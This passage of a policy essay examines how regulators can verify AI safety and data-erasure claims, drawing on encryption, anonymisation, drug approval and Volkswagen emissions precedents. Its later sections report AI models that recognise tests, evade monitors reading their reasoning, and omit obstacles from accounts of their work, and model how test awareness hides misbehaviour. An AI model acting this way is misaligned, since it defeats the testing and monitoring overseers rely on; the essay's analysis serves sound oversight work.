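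The patient would also have to show that the model holds her data. The CNIL accepts that a company generally can't find everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help, and suggests that developers ask the person for prompts that make the model output the data. She could hardly supply any if only hospital staff can use the model. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that companies could use this difficulty to avoid requests altogether.

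Filters can create a privacy problem of their own. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone except one woman, people may guess that she asked for erasure. The CNIL therefore prefers filters that use general rules to detect and mask personal data, rather than a list of people who have objected.

Companies must follow technical progress because they may later have to grant requests that they can now refuse. But the CNIL sets no date or event for reviewing past refusals, so a person whose request was refused may have to follow the research herself and reapply.

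### Weak anonymisation in ordinary databases

Organisations also struggle with deletion where it is technically much simpler. For the enforcement review the EDPB published in February 2026, 32 authorities looked at how organisations handled erasure requests during 2025, and 764 organisations responded.

Many organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, sometimes because they wanted to keep it for statistics. Some only masked part of a record or replaced names with codes, which anyone who holds the key can reverse. The EDPB notes that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Size was a poor guide to quality, as some mid-sized organisations used strong methods and some large ones used weak masking. The lack of clear technical standards may partly explain why quality varied.

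Half of the authorities that responded were also concerned about back-ups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for removing a person's data from them. An AI company that restores an old data set from a back-up could train its next model on records it had promised to erase.

The review shows that some organisations treat data as deleted when it isn't, even in databases that an inspector could check. It doesn't show how common weak anonymisation is across Europe. Fewer than one in ten of the 7,943 organisations contacted responded, and more than half of those that did were public bodies. Most respondents hadn't received any erasure requests in the previous two years. The review wasn't about AI models, but its findings give authorities more reason to ask for evidence when a company says it has deleted data from one.

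### US orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered some companies to destroy models along with the data. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*, by analogy with orders to give up illegal profits.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts | The photos from deactivated accounts, face data used without consent, and models developed with users' photos or face data |
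| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models developed with it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and models developed with them |

The Rite Aid case was mainly about harmful use of face recognition rather than unlawful collection of data. The FTC also banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

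The companies had to confirm the destruction in writing, under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could ask for further reports and records. The orders didn't require an outside expert to search for surviving copies or to test later models for traces of the data, so the main evidence of compliance was the companies' own statements.

Everalbum had closed its photo app before the order and carried on as Paravision, a face recognition business. The company said it had already released a new model that used no data from the app's users. The order therefore didn't remove it from the face recognition market, which it had entered using those users' photos. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

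The FTC later ordered other companies to destroy models or algorithms, including the doorbell camera company Ring in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. In July 2025, however, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

### Is destruction the only remedy anyone can check?

Destruction is easier to verify than unlearning, which an inspector can't confirm from a model's weights. If a company says it has destroyed a model, the inspector can search for the files, and customers can see whether the product is still available.

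Deleting the model also takes away what the company gained from the data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in the Everalbum case that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that owed much of their value to ill-gotten data.

But an authority can't be certain that a model has been destroyed, because a sworn statement can't rule out a hidden copy or a new model trained on the old one's answers. An auditor can also check full retraining, which amounts to destroying the model and replacing it, in much the same way, by confirming that the company removed the data, started again from fresh weights and withdrew the old model.

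The case against destruction is strongest for large general-purpose models. One person's records may be a tiny part of the training data, while the model may have been very expensive to train and millions of people may rely on it. Under the factors in Opinion 28/2024, an authority would struggle to justify destroying such a model over one forum post. The drawback is that a model becomes safer from a destruction order as the company spends more on it and mixes more lawful data with the unlawful data.

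Proportionality should therefore depend partly on how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. A face recognition model built largely from users' photos is a good candidate for destruction. For a single post in a very large data set, an authority could more reasonably require the developer to add a filter at once and remove the post from the training data before the next full training run, by a fixed date. This is close to the CNIL's idea of periodic retraining. Retraining erases the data only if the next model starts from fresh weights rather than the old model's.

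None of these remedies works well once a company has let the public download a model. Article 17 then requires the company to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others using the data. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded such a model. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

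## What do earlier rules on encryption, anonymised data, medicines and car emissions teach?

Regulators accepted technical measures as proof of compliance long before they regulated AI models. In rules on encryption, anonymised data, medicines and car emissions, they relied on a method or test that later proved weaker than they had assumed. These failures are well documented, and most led regulators to change what they accept.

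### Encryption

When someone steals a laptop that holds a US hospital's patient records, the hospital normally has to tell the patients. A safe harbour exempts the hospital if it had secured the records with a method named in guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued in 2009. The hospital has to show only that it had encrypted the files in a recognised way and that nobody had obtained the key, not that the thief failed to read them.

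Current HHS guidance takes its technical content from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the US government. Stored records must be encrypted in a way that is consistent with a NIST guide. For records in transit, the hospital can follow other NIST guides or use a product validated under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for hardware and software that encrypts data. A hospital that kept the key on the stolen laptop couldn't rely on the safe harbour.

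To validate a product, an independent accredited laboratory tests it, and NIST and a Canadian partner agency review the results. Each certificate states its limits. One certificate from NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) covers encryption software for applications written in the Go programming language. It has a sunset date of 12 November 2031, applies only while the software runs in its approved mode, and gives no assurance about the security of keys loaded from elsewhere.

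NIST also retires whole standards. It approved a successor to FIPS 140-2 in 2019 and had stopped accepting products for new certificates under the old standard by April 2022. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, though agencies may still buy and use those products for existing systems. But an expiry date is less useful if nobody updates the rules that refer to the certificate. HHS last reviewed its guidance in July 2013, and the guidance still names FIPS 140-2. A hospital that follows it literally would look for a certificate under a standard that, on NIST's timetable, no longer has any active ones.

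#### How NIST retired DES and SHA-1

The best-known standard that NIST has retired is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. When the US government adopted DES in 1977, it expected the standard to last 15 years and planned to review it every five, according to NIST's *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard* (2004). DES keys were 56 bits long, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and anyone with a fast enough machine could read a message by trying them all.

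Reviews in 1983, 1987 and 1993 reaffirmed DES. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) reports that by 1993 there was concern about the key's length, but that NIST thought it long enough for the standard's expected life.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and would have needed about nine and a half days to try every key, so the EFF was fairly lucky to finish in 56 hours. Even so, the EFF had shown that an organisation did not need a government's budget to carry out the attack.

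NIST then limited DES to older systems, starting in March 2000, and told agencies to prefer Triple DES, which applies the same method three times with different keys. It also wrote into the standard that any technological breakthrough or mathematical weakness would trigger a re-evaluation. NIST withdrew the standard with *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005), almost seven years after the EFF's demonstration.

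The scheduled reviews had not been enough. The key length was public, and the uncertainty was how soon someone could build a machine to break the encryption. NIST at least had a replacement ready, having told agencies in 1997 that they could use Triple DES if they needed more security.

SHA-1, a *hash function*, has taken longer to retire. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually signs that fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. NIST dates SHA-1 to 1995 and the first serious attack on it to 2005. It urged a rapid move to other hash functions in 2006, discouraged SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011, and plans to end the use of SHA-1 for protecting new data by 31 December 2030. After that date, certified products that include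 SHA-1 as an approved method will move to the historical list, according to NIST's policy on hash functions.

The 25 years between the 2005 attack on SHA-1 and its planned retirement are easier to justify because the attack threatened some uses much more than others. NIST first restricted the uses that depended on nobody finding two different files with the same hash, and allowed others to continue. People will also need SHA-1 after 2030 to check files signed long ago. A regulator that learns of a weakness in an AI technique could likewise stop accepting it for one purpose and keep accepting it for another. For example, a fragile text watermark might still help a provider estimate how much unedited AI text is in circulation, even if it can't show that a news article is free of AI text.

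#### The cost of retiring a method early

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break several widely used encryption methods, and NIST is trying to replace them before that happens. Attackers can already copy encrypted data to read later. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. The US government therefore aims to finish replacing the vulnerable methods by 2035, and its most sensitive systems must adopt new ways of agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's new standards. Both companies supported a faster move to those standards.

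Certification can slow that move. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added the new methods in April 2025, but its certificate came about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 certification records that Hurst examined covered either of two main new methods. An organisation that may use only certified products can therefore face a deadline it has no way to meet. The same could happen with AI if a law allowed only certified watermarks and a newer, uncertified one was harder to remove.

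Another weakness of the health-data rule is that the HHS guidance makes no provision for encryption that is broken after a theft. If a thief copies records while the encryption is sound and reads them ten years later, once it can be broken, the patients may never have been warned. A company that publishes a model's weights creates a similar problem, because it can't add protection to the copies later.

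Regulators can't copy these rules directly for AI because cryptographers usually know much more about the strength of the methods being certified. They can estimate how many steps the best known attack on a cipher takes, and they know that each extra bit of key length doubles the work of trying every key. Nobody can give a comparable figure for removing a text watermark or recovering "forgotten" knowledge from a large language model. NIST's laboratories check whether a product correctly implements an algorithm that others have already attacked for years. A certificate for an AI watermark could also confirm correct implementation, but nobody has established how strong the watermark itself is. A five-year certificate would also last far too long, because a provider may replace the model several times in that period, and a new model can weaken a watermark.

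### Anonymised data

Unlike encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, anonymisation should be irreversible. US health privacy rules offer two ways to show that patient data no longer identifies anyone.

Under the list method, the organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year, and at least the last two digits of the five-digit postcode. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

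An expert with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification is "very small", considering who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get. The expert must document the methods and results.

An inspector can check the list quickly, and a small clinic can afford to follow it. But whoever writes a list has to decide in advance which details identify people. An expert can consider the particular data, such as a record of a rare disease in a small state, but two experts may disagree, and the rule gives no number for a "very small" risk. Some experts limit their approval to a fixed period, although the rule doesn't require it.

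The list works well against the attack it was designed to stop. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a data set without names by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode to a voter register she had bought for $20. The list requires the removal of full birth dates and full postcodes. In a later test for the US government, researchers tried to re-identify about 15,000 patient records prepared in line with the list, and succeeded with two.

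#### The Netflix study

People can also be identified from ordinary information that no list of identifiers would include. In 2006 the film service Netflix published about 100 million ratings by roughly 480,000 subscribers for a $1 million competition to improve its recommendations. It had replaced names with numbers and altered some of the data. Each record contained little more than films, scores and dates.

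Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, asked how much an outsider would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record:

| What the outsider knows | Share of subscribers the outsider can single out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days | 68% |
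| Six correct ratings out of eight for films outside the 500 most popular, with no dates | 84% |

People could learn this much about a colleague from a few conversations about films. The method worked because most people's taste in films is unusual once you set aside the big hits. Small errors did little to protect subscribers, because very few had even roughly similar records.

The researchers also compared the data with public reviews by about 50 users of IMDb, a film website, and found two subscribers whose records almost certainly matched. This result is much smaller than 99% because the sample was tiny, Netflix had published fewer than a tenth of its subscribers' records, and many IMDb users may never have used Netflix. The 99% measures how distinctive the records are to someone who already has the information, while the two matches show that a stranger could get that information for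 at least some people. A regulator assessing a similar claim would need both kinds of result.

Netflix cancelled a planned second competition in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission, but it couldn't recall the data people had already downloaded.

#### The EU's draft of July 2026

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, cites the Netflix study among its examples of linking attacks that cope with inaccurate data. In place of a list of identifiers, the draft uses three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous:

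- *No Record Isolation:* no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- *No Linkage:* nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- *No Inference:* nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that depends on more than general knowledge.

The Netflix data would have failed at least the first two. The third also covers totals and averages, which contain no individual records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team earn a total of €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

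The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on someone's data by producing the anonymised data again without that person's record. If the same conclusion follows, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Researchers define machine unlearning with much the same comparison.

If data passes all three criteria, a company can safely treat it as anonymous. If it fails any of them, the company has to check whether that failure would let anyone identify a person. An attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large data set, but it has to give the attacker reasonable confidence in the result. An attacker who guesses employees' salaries and gets one right hasn't identified anybody if they can't tell which guess was right.

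Companies can test whether data is anonymous against everything anyone might be able to do, or assess each likely recipient separately. The EDPB warns that a company that assesses recipients separately may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because it doesn't know what one of them can do. AI developers face this danger too, since they rarely know what other data their users hold.

#### What happens when technology improves

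The US list stays the same when attacks improve, and an organisation that follows it remains protected unless it actually knows of a problem. Under the EDPB's draft, data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant, and the company is then accountable for what it does with it. A company has to consider current technology and developments it can reasonably foresee. The EDPB expects identification to become more likely over time, and notes that AI agents will probably make it cheaper to run attacks and gather information from several public sources.

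The draft is much less strict about who must notice when anonymised data has become personal data. It calls periodic reassessment good practice "wherever possible and as appropriate", and sets no interval. It recommends safety margins so that a finding of anonymity stays valid as attackers improve, but doesn't say how large they should be. Companies that assessed their data under the previous guidance, from 2014, aren't expected to repeat the assessment. Such a company could follow the draft and still hold personal data without knowing it.

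Of the four precedents, this one is closest to the problem of personal data in AI models. The EDPB applies the No Inference criterion to models directly, because a user may be able to extract information about a particular person by prompting one. But models differ from data sets in two important ways. First, a model's weights have no column of birth dates that an organisation could delete, as it could from a table. Second, any researcher can test a public data set, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did, while a company that offers its model only through a chat window can limit what outsiders try.

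### Medicines

Proving in a trial that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer or feel better can take many years. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence. A company can show that its drug improves a *surrogate endpoint* (a stand-in measure, such as tumour shrinkage) that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then normally has to confirm the benefit in further trials while the drug is on sale.

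A watermark detector's success rate is also a stand-in for what legislators want, which is less deception. The FDA's experience suggests that regulators need to give the follow-up as much attention as the first decision.

The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one late trial. The 35 are a better measure of the problem, because some of the 104 approvals were too recent for their trials to be expected to have finished.

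Confirmation also does not always show that patients are better off. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, 29 had regular approval, ten were no longer approved, and seven were still waiting. But confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%), so the FDA had confirmed several uses on the basis of another stand-in measure, such as the time before the cancer got worse. These measures can be reasonable, but a regulator that replaces one stand-in with another may never find out whether people are better off.

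#### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a drug for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, based mainly on a trial of 463 women. About 36% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a stand-in for healthier babies.

Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019 and showed no significant difference between the two groups. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the treated group were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, the company contested the proposal, and a hearing followed two years later. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and about four years after the trial results.

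Approval had made it harder to carry out the trial needed to check whether approval was right. Once doctors in the United States could prescribe the drug, fewer women there were willing to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited most participants in other countries. It then argued that the result didn't settle the question because those women had a lower risk of early birth than American patients.

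AI regulators could face the same difficulty. If every major chatbot has to watermark its text, researchers will have no similar unmarked chatbot for comparison, so they will find it hard to measure whether watermarks reduce deception. The best time to arrange a comparison is before the requirement begins or while providers are introducing watermarks in stages.

#### The powers Congress added in 2022

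In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over accelerated approval:

- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- By the time of approval, it must set conditions for the trial, which can include the number of participants and a target completion date.
- Companies have to report on their progress about every six months.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out with due diligence.
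- A company that fails to conduct the trial with due diligence, or to submit its reports, breaks the law.

The requirement to start the confirmatory trial early addresses the Makena problem best, because a company can finish recruiting patients before the drug is generally available. A faster withdrawal procedure helps only once the trial has produced a result.

Medicine has advantages that AI regulation lacks. Doctors broadly agree on how to count deaths and early births, but there is no agreed measure of how much deception a watermark prevents. Researchers can assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, while a law on marking AI content applies to everyone at once. Diseases such as cancer can become resistant to a drug, but people who want to remove a watermark can read about how it works and download a tool to defeat it. An eight-year trial is also of little use for an AI model that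 the company will replace within a year.

The moral case for early acceptance is weaker too. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept an uncertain drug, and will gain if it works. When a regulator accepts an unproven unlearning method, the company gains legal certainty, while the people whose data may still be in the model bear a risk they did not choose.

### Car emissions

In the Makena case the company ran an honest trial and the stand-in turned out to be misleading. Volkswagen manipulated the test itself.

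To get a diesel car approved in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that it met limits on nitrogen oxide emissions. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Manufacturers knew the pattern, so engineers could write software that recognised it. Volkswagen's software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

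Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had hired them to test diesel cars on American roads, where it expected to find clean cars that could serve as an example to Europe. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary routes, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

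| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel car could also meet it on most roads. Without that comparison, Volkswagen could have argued that diesel emissions are hard to control outside a laboratory.

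Volkswagen blamed the results on technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had installed the software that cheated the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

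Outsiders could measure the exhaust from the three test cars, but they could not find out why it was so dirty. The manufacturer explained why only after regulators threatened to withhold its next approval. A regulator that finds a watermark missing from a provider's text would have much the same problem until the provider explained how its system decides when to apply the mark.

#### Europe takes the test onto the road

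European cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and Volkswagen's software was only one reason. In 2014 the ICCT collected road measurements for 15 modern diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times the EU limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Manufacturers had designed many cars to do well in a laboratory test that lasted 20 minutes and included little hard acceleration.

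The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, and the scandal increased the pressure to finish it. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass it as well as a laboratory test. A driver takes a car fitted with portable equipment through towns and along country roads and a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes. Traffic, weather and the driver vary from trip to trip, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

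Cars did not have to meet the 80-milligram limit on the road straight away:

| Applied to new models from | Permitted multiple of the limit | Milligrams per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The Commission justified the allowance on the grounds that manufacturers needed time to adapt and portable equipment made measurement errors. Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued in court that it had in effect raised a limit set by legislators. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. The cities had a reasonable objection to the first multiple, which was far larger than measurement error could explain. But regulators still learned more from a loose limit on the road than from a strict one in a laboratory, and the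 Commission tightened the road limit afterwards.

The road test also has limits, because it allows only certain ranges of temperature and altitude, and engineers can design for those ranges. Volkswagen's repair for its older European cars shows how this can happen. The updated software fully controlled emissions only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below 1,000 metres, although much of Europe is colder than 15 degrees for much of the year. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2022 that software of this kind was also, in principle, a prohibited "defeat device".

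Europe also added checks after sale. Since September 2020 national authorities have had to test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Manufacturers therefore have to expect tests on cars they didn't select.

#### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Volkswagen's emissions controls worked when they were switched on, so its false claim didn't involve an immature technique. Road tests are still valuable because they reveal a failure whether or not anyone intended it. Intention may be even harder to establish with AI. Investigators could find the code that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to detect the test, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

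Car regulators also had a legal emissions limit and an instrument to measure emissions, whereas the EU Code sets no pass mark for watermarks. A car stays largely the same in the year after it is sold, but a provider can change a hosted model overnight. An authority therefore has to record which version it tested and repeat the test after important changes.

### What each precedent supplies

The four cases offer different remedies, and each remedy has a condition that regulators have sometimes neglected.

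| Precedent | What it supplies | AI evidence it would suit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Expiry dates | A provider's test results for its watermark | Replacements that are ready in time, and rules that keep up with the certificates |
| Anonymised data | Reassessment | A claim that nobody can extract personal data from a model | A fixed date and someone responsible for it |
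| Medicines | Conditional acceptance | A stand-in measure, such as a detection rate | A confirmatory study that starts early, and a quick way to withdraw acceptance |
| Car emissions | Tests in real use | Watermarks and filters in products that people already use | A number that counts as failure, and products the company didn't select |

Expiry dates and reassessment ensure that someone reviews a technique again, but DES passed three reviews before the EFF built a machine that could crack it. Reviews work better when they include a serious attempt to defeat the technique. Conditional acceptance suits a technique that might work and would do limited harm if it failed in the meantime. It is a poor choice where the harm would be permanent, as when a company publishes a model that may still contain someone's medical history.

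In three of the four cases, outsiders exposed the problem using things they could easily get. The EFF attacked a message published for a competition, the Netflix researchers downloaded the data, and the West Virginia team drove ordinary cars. Makena's failure emerged from a study that the FDA had required the company to run. Most outsiders can't run Claude's watermark detector or look inside a company's model. Independent tests of AI safety techniques would therefore require regulators to obtain that access or make companies give it to independent researchers.

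## How far can safety measures for the most advanced AI models be taken as proof?

Rules for the most capable AI models deal with rare and very large harms, such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or a model that escapes human control. Researchers could measure a Volkswagen's emissions by driving it, but nobody can safely wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a safeguard works. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, most of which the developers produce.

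### What developers have to show

| Rule | What the developer shows | What the developer decides for itself | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code, safety chapter | A safety framework, and a report on each model that justifies its release | Which risks are acceptable, and which tests and safeguards to use | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are law, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August |
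| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessment for each new model | Nearly all the content of the framework | In effect since 1 January |
| White House Accord | Safety controls, an internal safety team, an external auditor and board oversight | The controls, the standards for them and the auditor | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is separate from the code on marking content, describes one way to meet these requirements in its Safety and Security chapter. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons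 of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Their tests must be at least state of the art, and their safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks.

Each company sets its own tiers of risk and decides which it will accept, but it must justify the decision to the AI Office. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This could be the most useful requirement in the chapter, because a company can't easily ignore those conditions later if it has written them down. Companies normally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

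The AI Office is still explaining to signatories how parts of the chapter work. According to Uuk, it told them at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that studying how people use a released model, and how it behaves in use, can count towards the monitoring they have promised. Participants also discussed *marginal-risk clauses*, under which a company could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had already released one. The Office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Without that limit, all companies could end up being held only to the standard of the weakest safety case in the industry.

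SB 53 gives companies more discretion. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as it follows it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could matter when a company publishes a favourable figure but omits another that qualifies it.

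A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its own safety policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin also complained that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

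President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, the newest of the three, on 29 September 2026. Its supporters call it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

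The Accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. The published dates don't include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

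The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that an auditor would check. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company runs every control it listed without finding out whether any of them would stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had already begun working with outside evaluators by October, when it gave employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

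Under all three sets of rules, the regulator reviews safety measures that the company chose. Four measures that developers now use show how much can depend on which result the regulator sees.

### Removing dangerous material before training

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

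Filtering lowered the new model's score from 90.5% to 81%, making it safer than the model Moonshot could otherwise have released. But a regulator who tracked only that fall would have missed that the new model still scored almost two and a half times as high as the one it replaced. Filtering reduced the increase from one model to the next by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

Filtering avoids the traces that unlearning often leaves, because the model is never trained on the material. But the model can still learn a good deal about attacking software from ordinary programming texts, since fixing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. That may be why the score stayed so high.

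Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November. Filtering the training data is a sensible precaution for a model that anyone can download, because the protection doesn't depend on separate software that the company controls. But people can also train a downloaded model, so a regulator would want to know the score after further training as well as on the day of release.

Moonshot's stated aim was to limit misuse. Its figures support the modest claim that its measures do this, but not a claim that the model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

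### Tests that the model may recognise

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation, such as a simulated office with access to email and files, and records what it does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. A regulator who read only those results would have concluded that the new model behaved at least as well as the old one.

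OpenAI's system card, its report on its safety tests, makes that conclusion less certain. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a model can recognise tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be tests and 5% of those it takes to be real, and it recognises half of all tests, testers will see it misbehave 3% of the time. If the next version behaves the same way but recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will fall to 1.4%, but customers will be no better off. Volkswagen's software had the same effect on laboratory emissions figures.

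The published results don't show that this happened with Astra. A model can recognise a test and behave no differently, so the improvement may be real. But the result alone can't prove that it is, and a good score becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. A company should therefore report signs of test recognition next to the score, as OpenAI did, and a regulator should be suspicious of a score reported without them. These signs may still understate the problem, because a model could recognise a test and give no sign of it. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

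OpenAI also disclosed that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and says they substantially reduce these omissions. This is useful evidence about Codex, but a regulator would need separate results for other products built on the same model, since they may not include those instructions.

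The AI Office's point about studying real use is helpful here because records of what a model did for actual customers are less likely to be distorted in this way. However, these records come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Readings of a model's internal activity

Researchers in *interpretability* study the calculations inside a model instead of its answers. If they could read those calculations reliably, they might be able to detect a model that behaves well only in tests. Regulators would then have evidence that didn't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

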